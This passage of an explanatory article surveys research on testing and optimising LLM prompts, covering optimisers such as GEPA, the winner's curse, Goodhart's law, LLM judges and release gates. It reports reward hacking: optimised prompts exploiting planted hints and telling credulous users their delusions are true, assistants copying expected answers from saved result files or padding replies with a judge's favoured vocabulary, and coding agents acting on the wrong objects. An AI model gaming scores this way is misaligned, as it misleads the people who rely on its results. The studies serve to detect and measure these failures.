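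Some LiveCodeBench answers improved. One problem asks for the shortest route that visits every city in a road network. With the original text, a model doubled the total length of the roads and subtracted the longest single road, which gave 14 on the sample. Without the line that limited road lengths, the same model subtracted the longest path through the network instead and got the correct answer, 11. Akli and colleagues think that the limit, next to a warning about large numbers, led the model towards the wrong method.

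That may be what happened in this case, but the totals suggest a more ordinary explanation for most of the gains. The study also added typos and formatting noise without removing any requirements. Its counts for all edits imply the following changes on LiveCodeBench, added up over the ten models:

| Edit | Wrong answers that became right | Right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One constraint removed | 294 | 387 |
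| Typos and formatting noise | 296 | 338 |

Noise fixed as many answers as removing a constraint did. The improvements also don't cluster on particular problems. On 27 of the 1,055 problems, at least two models improved after a constraint was removed. If each model's gains had fallen at random, there would have been about 31 such problems. Most of the gains therefore look like ordinary brittleness. The study gives good evidence that redundancy protects a detailed prompt, but much weaker evidence that developers should make prompts vaguer.

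### Requirements that nobody has noticed

All these experiments begin with a list of requirements, which a developer may not have. Yang and colleagues calculate how many outputs a developer would have to read to discover a missing requirement. Let r be the share of inputs to which it applies, v the share of those where the model violates it, and d the chance that the reader notices a violation. For a 95% chance of discovery, the number is:

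N = log(0.05) / log(1 − r × v × d)

If a requirement applies to a fifth of inputs, the model violates it half the time and the reader always notices, N is 29. If the reader notices only one violation in ten, N rises to 299. If nobody would recognise the violation, d is zero and reading more outputs won't reveal it. A missing visa reminder is easy to overlook because the itinerary looks complete without it.

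Automated tests have the same limit, because somebody has to think of a requirement before anyone can write a check for it. If nobody at the travel company has thought of visas, no test will fail an itinerary for leaving out a visa reminder, however many times the company runs the tests.

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents 48 tasks with complete instructions, then with the goal, the context or the constraints made vague or left out. Unclear constraints lowered the completion rate by only 2.1 points, but compliance with the intended constraints fell by 73.0 points. A test that checked only whether the agents finished the work would have missed almost the whole effect. Compliance fell this much partly because the researchers deliberately gave the agents access to forbidden tools.

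GPT-4o proposed many of the requirements that the Carnegie Mellon annotators later judged important, so a model can help a developer think of missing requirements. Customers' complaints can also reveal them, but only after the system has failed. A developer can't tell from either method when the list of requirements is complete.

### The reply from common sense

Developers often leave gaps on purpose and expect the model to fill them as a sensible person would. This is much of what makes prompts useful. The shop doesn't have to explain that "pls" means "please" or that a customer who writes in French probably wants a reply in French. If a prompt had to cover every case like these, it would be as laborious to write as code and still less precise.

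The 41.1% figure and the high rate for formatting partly support this reply. Common sense works less well when the right action depends on particular circumstances. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) presents 205 scenarios in which a simple request has an unstated constraint, such as someone's privacy, that an agent could discover by looking around. The best of 16 models passed 48.3% of them. Because the scenarios target hidden difficulties, models should do better on ordinary requests.

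Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, gave coding agents maintenance jobs, wording each in up to 32 ways while keeping the files, tools and correct action the same. Some wordings named the exact object to delete, and others said something like "the old one" when several objects fitted that description. Among runs where the agents acted, 55.8% to 67.8% affected the wrong object or went further than necessary. These rates don't describe normal use, because most of the wordings were vague and the agents could act without confirmation, but they show that agents often guess when they could ask. An agent has no reason to ask about a constraint it doesn't know exists, and Huang and colleagues estimate that answering the questions their agents did ask would let them complete unfinished work but leave most constraint violations in place.

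Nor can common sense settle whether the shop should refund a leaking kettle or replace it, so the owner has to choose.

When a model meets a requirement by default, a developer can leave the instruction out of the prompt and still test for the behaviour. Yang and colleagues recommend checking every known requirement after each change of prompt or model, whether or not the prompt states it. If the travel assistant reliably mentions visas without being told to, its developer can delete the instruction and keep the test. If a later model stops mentioning visas, the test will fail and the developer can put the instruction back.

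## Experiments that optimise prompts against a score

A prompt optimiser such as COPRO, which Yang and colleagues tested, scores many versions of a prompt and keeps the best. The winning score is usually too high. The winner may have been lucky with its test cases, or the score may reward something other than what the developer wants:

measured score = true quality + fault in the scoring + luck with the cases

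As with the shop's handover target, fresh cases expose luck but not a faulty score, because they replace only the last term.

### The luckiest of fifty prompts

Suppose the shop tries 50 versions of its prompt, and every one handles exactly 80% of conversations correctly. The shop scores each version on 100 cases, with independent errors, so each score has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/100), or 4 points. The highest of 50 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring version will score about 89%. On new cases, it will score about 80%.

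| Versions tried | Best score, 100 cases each | Best score, 1,000 cases each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 10 | 86% | 82% |
| 50 | 89% | 83% |

Real optimisers score every version on the same cases, so the errors in the scores aren't independent. An easy set of cases raises all the scores together, and similar prompts tend to fail on the same cases. Both effects reduce the top-scoring version's lead over the others.

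Choosing the top scorer still makes sense if the versions really differ. Suppose their true success rates vary around 80% with a standard deviation s of 2 points, and the standard error e is still 4 points. On average, the winner's true lead is this share of its measured lead:

s²/(s² + e²) = 4/(4 + 16) = 20%

The highest-scoring of the 50 prompts would beat the average score by about 10 points, but its true success rate would be only 2 points above average. The shop would believe that the prompt handles 90% of conversations when it actually handles 82%.

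### How GEPA searches for a prompt

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, introduced an optimiser whose name is short for Genetic-Pareto. It works as follows:

1. The developer supplies a starting prompt, a set of cases and a scoring function. GEPA divides the cases into a training set and a validation set, then scores the starting prompt on the validation set.
2. GEPA chooses a prompt to improve from its pool, which at first holds only the starting prompt. It finds the top-scoring prompts for each validation case, drops any that another prompt makes redundant, and draws one of the rest at random. Prompts that lead on more cases have better odds.
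3. GEPA runs the chosen prompt on a small batch of training cases. It records the replies, the scores and any written feedback, such as an error message.
4. A language model reads the prompt and these records, diagnoses what went wrong and writes a new version.
5. GEPA runs the new version on the same batch. If the average score improves, GEPA adds the version to the pool and scores it on the whole validation set.
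6. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average validation score.

Step 2 can keep a version that handles gift cards unusually well even if its average score is mediocre. On four tasks with a small Qwen model, this method gained 12.4 points over the starting prompt, compared with 6.1 for always improving the current best prompt. Step 6 makes the same choice as in the fifty-prompt example, so luck inflates the validation score of the prompt that GEPA returns.

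### Reported and real gains

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this inflation by testing GEPA's prompts on 600 questions that the optimiser never used. Two of the tasks involve classification: TREC sorts questions by type, and Banking77 sorts bank customers' messages by what they want. The third is the school mathematics set GSM8K. With only 16 validation questions, the average gains in percentage points were:

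| Task | Gain on the validation set | Gain on unused questions |
|---|---|---|
| TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 |

With 256 validation questions, the two figures differed by at most 3 points. With 16, the inflation was also large when GEPA started from a prompt it had already optimised. These runs appeared to gain a further 25 points on both classification tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

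However, GEPA's real gains were about the same with 16 validation questions as with 256, probably because scoring each prompt on fewer questions let it try far more prompts (a pool of 91 against 9 in the longer runs). MIPROv2, an older optimiser that chooses from a fixed list of instructions, did benefit from the larger set on TREC, where its real gain rose from 5.8 to 11.4 points. A small validation set can therefore be good enough to guide a search even if its scores are useless for reporting the result.

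In theory, noise can make a prompt steadily worse. Suppose every proposed edit lowers true accuracy by one point, and each comparison uses fresh cases and has a random error of 4 points. About 40% of the edits will appear to help. After 20 rounds, a team that accepts those edits will have made about eight changes, with an average measured gain of nearly 3 points each, but its prompt will be about 8 points worse.

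Hu and Tang studied simpler loops in which Qwen models rewrote their own instructions, and found that only 4% to 39% of rewrites after the first were real improvements. But the predicted decline didn't appear in their main study. Even in the setting where they most expected it, the final prompts were only 0.6 points worse than the first, which is within the margin of error. These loops reused the same cases every round, so a prompt that had scored well on them by luck was hard to replace, which may have blocked harmful edits as well as good ones.

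Scoring the first and last prompts on 64 unused questions gives an estimate of how much of a gain is luck, which the loops' own scores can't provide. These estimates had no average bias, but a single one was still typically off by about 6 points, too much to confirm a small gain.

### When the score is wrong

Wahi set out the other problem formally in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026). Let R(x, y) be the true value of reply y to message x, and let R̂(x, y) be the score it receives. For a prompt p, the averages over messages and replies are:

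J(p) = E[R(x, y)]

Ĵ(p) = E[R̂(x, y)]

The optimiser searches for the prompt with the highest Ĵ. The clearest sign of over-optimisation is a step at which Ĵ rises and J falls. Adding test cases improves the estimate of Ĵ but doesn't bring Ĵ closer to J.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) attributes such failures partly to compression. A score reduces many qualities to one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument may receive the same score. When that happens, optimising against the score does not favour the proof, and the fabrication may be easier to produce.

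An imperfect score can still be harmless. If R̂ = R + c for some constant c, every score is wrong by the same amount, but the ranking of prompts is correct. The same is true of some quite inaccurate judges. Suppose an LLM judge passes a share a of good replies and a share b of bad ones. If a prompt produces good replies a share q of the time, its pass rate is:

aq + b(1 − q) = b + (a − b)q

This rises with q as long as a is greater than b. The judge therefore ranks prompts correctly if a and b are the same for all of them. The trouble starts when an edit changes b. In this example, the judge passes 95% of good replies:

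| Prompt | Good replies | Bad replies that the judge passes | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Better service | 90% | 20% | 87.5% |
| Same service, more persuasive wording | 80% | 60% | 88% |

An optimiser would choose the last prompt. A developer who had checked the judge against people's marks on the original prompt's replies would have had no warning, because b was only 20% on those replies.

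### More selection can make the result worse

The simplest way to optimise against a score is best-of-n selection, which generates n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. Wahi works through an invented case with five possible outputs. The third is the most valuable, and the model produces it 16% of the time. The two outputs with the highest scores are rare and poor. The given probabilities imply these averages:

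| Outputs generated | Average score of the one kept | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Choosing the highest-scoring of eight outputs usually finds one of the better replies, but choosing from a thousand nearly always finds the rare reply that the score overvalues most. Whether more selection makes the chosen reply worse depends on where the scoring errors lie. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the outcome depends on how often the score is wrong by a very large amount. When errors are long-tailed, meaning that huge mistakes are rare but not negligible, extra optimisation is more likely to do harm than merely stop helping.

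OpenAI measures optimisation by how far it moves the distribution of outputs from the original. For best-of-n, this distance is log n − (n − 1)/n, in nats, so choosing the best of 50 moves it about 2.9 nats. In OpenAI's work on tasks such as summarisation, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before true quality began to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples to go that far.

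The formula assumes blind sampling, so it doesn't show that trying a few dozen prompts with GEPA is safe. GEPA's rewriting model receives the scores and feedback before it writes, and can therefore find a fault in the scoring after far fewer attempts than blind sampling would need.

### Four varieties of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms by which optimising a measure weakens its connection to the goal. The shop could encounter all of them:

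| Variety | Mechanism | Example | Would fresh cases expose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing high scores also chooses errors that raise the score | The winning prompt was lucky with its cases | Yes, if the error is luck |
| Extremal | The usual relationship fails at extreme values | Short chats usually mean a solved problem, but one-line chats mean that the customer gave up | No |
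| Causal | An intervention raises the measure without improving the goal | Good replies tend to be longer, so the optimiser demands long replies | No |
| Adversarial | Someone with different goals exploits the measure | An agent copies from a file of expected answers | Only if the file lacks them |

Regressional Goodhart is the simplest variety, and Manheim and Garrabrant regard it as unavoidable with any inexact measure. Their model is M = G + noise, where M is the measure and G is the goal. The noise can be luck with the test cases, but it can also be a lasting feature of a prompt. If a judge gives one prompt unearned points for its tone, the prompt will keep that advantage on new test cases.

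The causal example is adapted from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a scoring model may learn to reward length. Selecting answers by that score then produces longer answers that are no better. The paper excluded adversarial effects because its models weren't capable of them, but warned that this could change.

### Three tasks with flawed rewards

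In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) gave the optimiser GEPA three tasks with deliberately exploitable scores. They also calculated a second score, closer to what a developer would want, but did not give it to the optimiser.

One task used multiple-choice questions, half of which included a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a fake answer field in the question's data. The proxy score rewarded the hinted answer on those questions and the correct answer on the rest. In another task, users asked whether a delusional idea was true. The proxy rewarded agreement if the user's history showed uncritical trust in AI, and sensible advice if it showed scepticism. This task imitates training on users' approval, a proxy that also gave OpenAI misleading results.

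In the last task, the model linked two words through a chain of common phrases. For example, "step up your game" links "step" and "game". The model then criticised its own answer. The grader read this criticism, so honestly admitting doubt could lower the score.

A Qwen model with 30 billion parameters did the tasks, while GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5 rewrote its prompt. Optimisation generally raised the proxy score and lowered the true score. The table shows some of the prompts with the highest proxy scores. Its last column covers only the test cases where the exploit was possible.

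| Task | Proxy score | True score | Cases where the model used the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with a hint in the data | 0.89 | 0.39 | 98% |
| Delusional ideas | 0.83 | 0.46 | 92% |
| Word chains | 0.63 | 0.24 | 92% |

The design guaranteed that the proxy score and the true score would conflict. A model that follows 98% of the hints and answers 80% of the other questions correctly gets a proxy score of (0.98 + 0.80)/2 = 0.89. Its true score is only about 0.40, because every hint is wrong. A model that ignored the hints would get roughly the reverse, with a low proxy score and a high true score.

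In most runs, Biddulph and Carroll also told the optimiser to look for exploits, because the rewriting models seemed reluctant to suggest them. The experiment is good evidence that an optimiser can write a scoring flaw into a prompt, but it doesn't show how often this happens without that instruction.

The optimised prompts usually described the exploit openly. One told the model to look for validation code in the question and obey it "regardless of the question's content or factual accuracy". Biddulph and Carroll told a language model which exploit to remove and had it delete such instructions. The proxy score fell, the true score rose and the prompted model used the exploit less often. The deletions left only a sentence about the answer format in a shortened version of the validation-code prompt.

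Deleting a known exploit from a prompt can leave others. In one word-chain example, the editing model removed the instructions to affirm every link. But the edited prompt still recommended joining almost any two nouns with "the", as in "aircraft, the, completion", and described ordinary word pairs as "acceptable and high-scoring". The task asked for set phrases whose meaning goes beyond their individual words, so this advice also looks like an exploit of a lenient grader.

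### A judge that rewarded vocabulary

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports a case from commercial use. An assistant checked contracts for violations and explained its findings, and an LLM judge compared the explanations with those of human reviewers. An optimiser changed the assistant's prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed passage full of the judge's preferred terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the assistant became no more precise at finding defects.

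This is the persuasive prompt from the earlier table, which the optimiser found without being told to cheat. New contracts marked by the same judge would probably have shown the same improvement. Wahi's framework paper repeats the figures, so the two papers count as one observation.

This result rests on few cases, since the test sets that graded explanations had at most 19 each. A rate of 23.1% fits 3 passes out of 13, while 80.0% fits 4 out of 5, 8 out of 10 or 12 out of 15. Unless Wahi pooled several sets, the two rates must therefore come from different numbers of cases. The rise is still probably too large to be chance, since rerunning an unchanged set usually moved the result by no more than one case. The finding that precision didn't change is less certain, because a moderate improvement could go unnoticed in a dozen or so cases.

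Other faults in the same systems came from the software around the judge. One optimiser, tuning a judge's prompt to match reference ratings of code, replaced the whole marking guide with a placeholder. The judge then returned text that the harness couldn't parse, and the harness recorded 3 out of 5 for everything without reporting an error. Because 3 was close to the average reference rating, the mean error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system promoted the prompt with the placeholder. In another case, a bug had labelled a contract as compliant although it lacked mandatory tax clauses, and the optimiser deleted the assistant's correct tax rules to match the label.

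Some assistants also copied the expected answers from saved results. One got a perfect score on 47 contract cases this way, and passed 68.1% of them without access to the files. Wahi noticed the copying because of a badly written case, where the expected answer was to flag an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. The assistant gave that answer, which no honest reading of the contract would have produced.

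Wahi's best evidence of a real improvement comes from a set of 100 cases, with 81 used for optimisation and 19 held back. The pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the first group and 10.5 on the second. Wahi considers the close match unlikely to be a coincidence, but a rise of 10.5 points on 19 cases is a net gain of only two passes. The same judge marked both groups, so the match also can't rule out a flaw in the judge.

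### The case for optimising prompts

Prompt optimisation can still improve a model's performance. Agrawal and colleagues reported GEPA's gains on separate test questions, so the inflation that Hu and Tang measured in validation scores doesn't apply to them. Across six benchmarks, GEPA raised the average score of a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters from 45.2% to 54.9%, and GPT-4.1 Mini's from 53.0% to 65.2%. Reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself, raised the Qwen model's average to 48.9% and needed about six times as many trial runs as GEPA.

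Several of these benchmarks, including one of competition mathematics problems, have definite answers, which leaves less room for flattering a judge. Prompts that GEPA had optimised for Qwen also raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9.0 points without any changes, so they probably contained useful advice about the tasks as well as tricks that suited Qwen. Even Hu and Tang, who set out to measure exaggeration, found a real improvement of 19 points on TREC.

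The gains vary by task. On an instruction-following benchmark, GEPA improved the Qwen model's score by less than two points, and a variant that merges prompts lowered it by almost nine.

People can also read optimised prompts. When models exploited the reward often, Biddulph and Carroll found that an LLM monitor detected the exploit more reliably by reading GEPA's prompts than by reading the written reasoning of models trained with reinforcement learning. The comparison favours prompts, because the two researchers chose simple exploits that a model can carry out without reasoning in writing. Prompts are still easier to edit than a model's weights, because a developer can delete a single sentence.

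However, reading a prompt doesn't always reveal its effect. Agrawal and colleagues also ran GEPA in reverse, looking for harmless-looking text that would lower GPT-5 Mini's score on competition mathematics. The prompt they found mixed the normal instructions with trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins, which a reviewer would probably have thought pointless. Accuracy fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model ended its replies with the literal placeholder "<final answer>" instead of a number.

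### Comparing models on one shared prompt

Leaving prompts unoptimised can arguably mislead too. Most benchmarks give every model the same prompt, but a company that adopts a model will usually adapt the prompt to it. In *Optimization before Evaluation*, Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2025) tested five models from 2024 on eight datasets, first with a shared prompt and then with instructions optimised for each model.

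Kendall's tau measures the agreement between the two rankings as the share of pairs of models in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Five models form ten pairs, so if six keep their order and four are reversed, tau is 0.2. Tau averaged 0.23 over the eight datasets, ranging from 0.95 for routing users' requests, where the order barely changed, to −0.40 for a chatbot that acts as a product consultant. On GSM8K, the smallest model of known size, with 8 billion parameters, ranked first.

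Some of this reordering may have little to do with optimisation. The brittleness experiments found that arbitrary rewording also changes rankings, and Sadjoli and colleagues did not test randomly reworded prompts for comparison. They also ran the optimiser only once per model and dataset. Some of the gains came from making the output usable. In a data-extraction task, for example, one model stopped returning empty values.

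A shop choosing between two models should still optimise a prompt for each, because it wants to know how each will perform with the prompt it would use. It should compare the results on cases that neither search has used. If it also looks at the optimiser's own scores, it should give both models the same number of attempts. In the example with 100 cases per version and independent errors, giving one model fifty attempts and the other five would put the first about four points ahead by luck alone.

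## Trials of test methods built for open-ended output

Exact comparison doesn't work for the refund assistant because its replies have no single correct wording. A test can instead check one fact about a reply, compare two replies, or count how often a kind of request succeeds. For qualities that code can't check, a test can use an LLM judge. Each of these methods depends on an assumption that the tester has to check separately, and recent trials show that these assumptions are often wrong.

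### Property tests and metamorphic tests

A property test checks a condition that every acceptable answer meets. For example, the assistant should never refund more than the customer paid, and it should never call the refund tool for a gift card. Ordinary code can check both. It is harder to check that the assistant never promises money unless the payment system has a record of the refund, because the test has to recognise a promise in free text. None of these tests needs a stored answer, so the shop can run them on any conversation, including real ones.

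If the property is right, a violation shows a fault, but a pass is much weaker evidence that the system works, because an assistant that refused every refund would satisfy all three conditions.

A metamorphic test checks whether two or more outputs are related as they should be. The tester changes a source input in a planned way to make a follow-up input, then runs both. For the shop, the source could be the message about the unopened frying pan, and the follow-up could be the same message with a greeting added. The assistant should make the same decision both times. Other edits should change the decision. If the tester moves the delivery date from 12 days ago to 40 days ago, a refund should become a refusal.

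An assistant that refuses everyone passes the first of these tests and fails the second. One that wrongly allows 35 days passes both. Zheng and colleagues therefore define a metamorphic relation as a necessary condition of correct behaviour. They add that violating it indicates a fault even when nobody knows which output is wrong.

This relation is too strict for a system that varies between runs. If the assistant refunds the pan 90% of the time whatever the wording, 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of pairs of runs will disagree. The greeting didn't cause these disagreements, so the shop has to compare refund rates over many runs, as it would for any rewording. The relation also assumes that the edit preserves the meaning. Software that paraphrases "unused" as "like new" changes the case, because a like-new pan may have been used.

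### Pass rates for groups of cases

A pass rate comes with a margin of error. If the assistant passes 45 of 50 independent cases, its pass rate p is 0.9, and an approximate 95% confidence interval is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 0.9 ± 0.08

With 200 cases the margin shrinks to about four points. Like the bound for clean test runs, the interval is valid only if the cases are realistic and the scoring is correct. It also doesn't show which customers the failures affect.

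Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, argued that regression tests should cover groups of similar cases ("slices"). They used four prompts to detect toxic comments with five models from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family, and treated each of the ten pairs of models as a possible update. On average, 10.9% of individual predictions went from right to wrong. If every case were a test that could block a release, about 22 tests in a set of 200 would newly fail with each update.

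Total accuracy can hide regressions. Updates that raised it still broke at least one correct prediction 87.9% of the time. This is less striking than it sounds, because a single lost answer was enough and the two datasets had 174 and 1,000 items. The makeup of the larger dataset is a better reason to measure accuracy separately for each group of items. It contained 959 harmless comments and 41 toxic ones, so a program that called everything harmless would have scored 95.9%, more than the 93.8% scored by the best combination of model and prompt. In the smaller dataset, 90% of the regressions fell on toxic discussions, which made up only 42.5% of the items.

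Under their proposal, a test fails when a group's pass rate drops by more than a set amount. The shop might see this after an edit:

| Group | Cases | Passes before | Passes after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unopened items | 100 | 88 | 97 |
| Gift cards | 50 | 45 | 48 |
| Faulty goods | 50 | 40 | 28 |
| Total | 200 | 173 | 173 |

The total hasn't changed, but the fall for faulty goods is about 2.7 standard errors, too large to be easily explained by chance. Smaller groups would locate a problem more precisely but produce more false alarms. If the shop checks 20 groups, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%.

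### Automating the choice of groups

Ma and colleagues relied on labels that came with their data, which most test sets lack. Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026), in *CASPER*, tried to find the groups automatically. Their test system was a coding agent that repairs reported bugs in Python projects, and their test set was SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 such bugs. The method works as follows:

1. The old version attempts all 500 repairs. CASPER records whether each one passed its tests and calculates ten measurements from the agent's log, such as the share of steps it spent on testing.
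2. An evolutionary search divides the bugs into groups, usually of between 5 and 19. It starts from random divisions and repeatedly recombines and alters the better ones. It favours groups whose members had the same result and similar measurements, and which differ from other groups.
3. After a change, the new version attempts one to four repairs from each group.
4. A classifier trained on other changes predicts whether each group got worse. Developers then examine the groups in order, starting with the likeliest regressions.

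The trial covered two changes of model and two real revisions that the agent's developers had made to its prompt. The first revision rewrote the instructions for submitting finished work, and the success rate fell from 56.4% to 50.6%, a net loss of 29 repairs. Chance could plausibly explain the drop only if the outcome had differed between the two versions on more than about 220 of the 500 bugs. The second revision replaced a text format for commands with tool calls and raised the success rate from 37.8% to 62.4%, but 12 of the 60 groups still got worse.

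On average, 97% to 98% of the members of a CASPER group had the same result, compared with 74% to 84% for two standard clustering methods. CASPER searches for groups with this quality, so it should score higher on this measure. To score the ranking, Muse and colleagues plotted the share of worsened groups that developers would have found as they worked down the list, and measured the area under the curve. The best areas were 0.60 to 0.61, compared with 0.40 to 0.45 for a random order.

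A random order is a weak baseline because it uses no results from the new version. Ranking the groups by the new failures among the same sampled repairs would have been a more informative baseline. The best results also required three or four repairs per group. Four from each of 52 groups is 208 of the 500, so the saving is a little over half. With one repair per group, the advantage over a random order was between 8% and 34%.

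The larger doubt is about how Muse and colleagues define a regression, which they count as any rise in a group's failures. Because the search builds groups from the old results, most groups contain only successes or only failures, and a group of successes can't improve. If a tenth of successful repairs would fail when the same version tried again, a group of six successes would have a 1 − 0.9⁶ = 47% chance of getting worse with no change to the system. Muse and colleagues set the temperature to zero but didn't rerun the old version to measure how much its results vary, so some of the 12 groups may have got worse by chance.

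CASPER also groups bugs by how the agent behaved, regardless of topic. A shop would know what to do if the assistant got worse at handling refunds for faulty goods, but it would have more trouble acting on a group of conversations in which the assistant looked up the order twice.

### Which promises a test set covers

Grouping can't help with cases that the test set lacks. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap. It collected claims about self-harm, violence and bias from the system cards for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, in which the developers describe how their models behave. It then checked which of those claims could be tested with SORRY-Bench, a public set of harmful requests.

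| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidate statements that software extracted | 178 |
| Safety claims among them, by majority vote of three researchers | 56 |
| Claims that somebody could test by prompting the model | 29 |
| Testable claims with at least one relevant benchmark prompt | 17 |

Of the 27 claims that prompting can't test, 18 concern internal behaviour or evaluations that an outsider can't repeat. Another six describe a single component, such as a safety filter, and no prompt could objectively settle the remaining three. These claims may well be true, but customers have to take the company's word for them.

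A prompt counted as relevant only if at least two of the three researchers thought the answer would be evidence about the claim. Sharing a topic with the claim wasn't enough. The shop could apply the same rule to its own prompt by listing each instruction and noting which test cases would expose a violation. Forty messages about refunds might include nothing about gift cards. The list would still leave out any requirement nobody had written down.

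A covered claim also needs a suitable oracle. The researchers could treat a refusal as the correct response for only 11 of the 29 testable claims. One of the other claims was that the model will occasionally comply with extreme misuse, so a compliant answer would support it.

### When judges flag rare failures

Both models refused more than 95% of the original requests. Moshood and colleagues then ran a metamorphic test with 1,836 reworded requests, assuming that a model that refuses a request should also refuse a reworded version. Three automated judges voted on every reply and flagged 312 apparent failures, in which a refusal had turned into compliance. Three people reviewed all 312 and confirmed 19, or 6.1%.

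Many of the tests were faulty. In 159 of the flagged cases, the rewording had removed the harmful intent, so the model had no reason to refuse. In another 65, the reviewers found the intent unclear or couldn't agree. The judges also made mistakes. Among the 135 cases where the intent had survived or was unclear, the reviewers decided that 94 of the replies didn't comply.

A spot check would have missed the first problem, because 89% of a sample of 150 reworded requests had kept their harmful intent. Among the flagged requests, only 28% had. Faulty tests were concentrated among these apparent failures because a model is right to answer a harmless question, but its answer was flagged anyway.

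When failures are rarer, a larger share of a judge's flags are false, even if its error rates stay the same. In one test, models answered about 3,400 reworded versions of requests they had refused. The judges put the failure rate at 9.1%, but the confirmed rate was 0.6%. Suppose ten of 1,000 conversations are real failures. A judge that catches nine of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other 990 will raise about 59 flags, of which only 15% are real.

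Repeating the test doesn't solve this. When the researchers ran the flagged requests four more times, the judges rated 80% of the new replies as compliant, so the pipeline mostly repeated its earlier verdicts, including the wrong ones.

Nobody reviewed the replies the judges had cleared, so the true number of failures could be higher than 19. Agreement among the reviewers was only moderate. The study also reports counterexamples to six of the nine claims it could test with refusals, but the published breakdown implies that a single reply from Claude accounts for four of the six.

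### When judges pass failed conversations

A false alarm takes up some of the shop's reading time, but a judge that passes a failed conversation may let a broken assistant reach customers. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) studied this error in customer-service conversations from τ-bench, where the final database state shows whether the agent succeeded. In a typical misleading transcript, the agent politely confirms a booking after the booking tool has returned an error.

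With a general marking guide, a judge with 7 billion parameters wrongly passed 17.3% of failed conversations. The researchers then used GEPA to rewrite the guide until the judge's verdicts matched known outcomes better, and the rate on new conversations fell to 11.5%. That is a drop of a third, though they describe it as roughly half, and the difference comes from three conversations. The two guides didn't differ significantly in overall agreement with the true outcomes. A larger judge might make fewer of these mistakes with either guide.

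For refunds, the shop can avoid the problem by having code check the payment records, so that the judge grades only the wording.

Where a judge is necessary, the shop can correct for its known errors. If the judge passes a share a of good replies and a share b of bad ones, the earlier formula for its pass rate can be turned round to estimate the true share of good replies:

q = (pass rate − b)/(a − b)

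Suppose the judge passes 82% of a large test set. Employees mark 50 of the replies by hand and find 40 good and ten bad. The judge passed 38 of the good replies, so a is 0.95, and two of the bad ones, so b is 0.20. The estimated share of good replies, q, is then (0.82 − 0.20)/(0.95 − 0.20), or about 83%. But ten bad replies are too few to estimate b well. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.56, and because of that uncertainty alone, q could be anywhere from 67% to 86%. To narrow this range, people would have to find and mark many more bad replies, which are scarce when the assistant is good.

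### Criteria that change during grading

The correction treats the employees' marks as the truth, so an LLM judge only moves the oracle problem to whoever checks the judge, and that person's standards may also change.

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, built EvalGen, a tool that helps developers check their graders. A model suggests criteria and writes several candidate checks for each, either as short programs or as prompts for a judge. Meanwhile, the developer marks some outputs as good or bad, and the tool keeps the checks that agree best with those marks. It reports how many bad outputs the checks caught and how many good ones they wrongly failed.

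Nine practitioners who use language models in commercial products tried the tool on a task adapted from a real one. Although they needed criteria to grade outputs, they learned what their criteria were by grading. They refined the criteria as they read more outputs, and some changed earlier grades. Some criteria arose only because of the particular outputs they had seen. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift and conclude that nobody can fully settle the criteria before reading outputs.

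An employee of the shop might accept the first few replies that quote the refund policy word for word, but decide by the tenth that they sound cold. A judge fitted to the early marks would then apply a standard that the employee has abandoned. If the employee graded the old prompt in January and the new one in June, part of the difference in scores could come from a change in the employee's standard. For a fairer comparison, the employee would grade all the replies again, mixed together and without knowing which prompt produced each one, which would double the grading work.

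Nine people working on one task can show that criteria drift happens, but not how much it changes a typical score. Criteria drift is also partly a benefit, because reading outputs is one of the few ways to discover a missing requirement. In *When Truth Is Undefined*, a talk based on evaluation work at Microsoft, Vinay makes the related point that evaluations usually treat disagreement between graders as noise, although several answers may be valid. If two employees disagree about refunding the leaking kettle, averaging their marks would hide a decision that the owner still has to make.

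### An automated release gate

A release gate combines several checks into one automatic decision about whether a new version can go out. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) reports on a gate for a marketing assistant that hadn't yet launched. The gate ran 38 times over four weeks and more than 20 internal releases. A typical run took about seven minutes.

| Check | Required | Range in 38 runs |
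|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed without a detected fault | at least 80% | 91.5% to 100% |
| Context kept during multi-turn research | at least 90% | always 100% |
| Response time, 95th percentile | under 15 seconds | 8.0 to 14.6 seconds |
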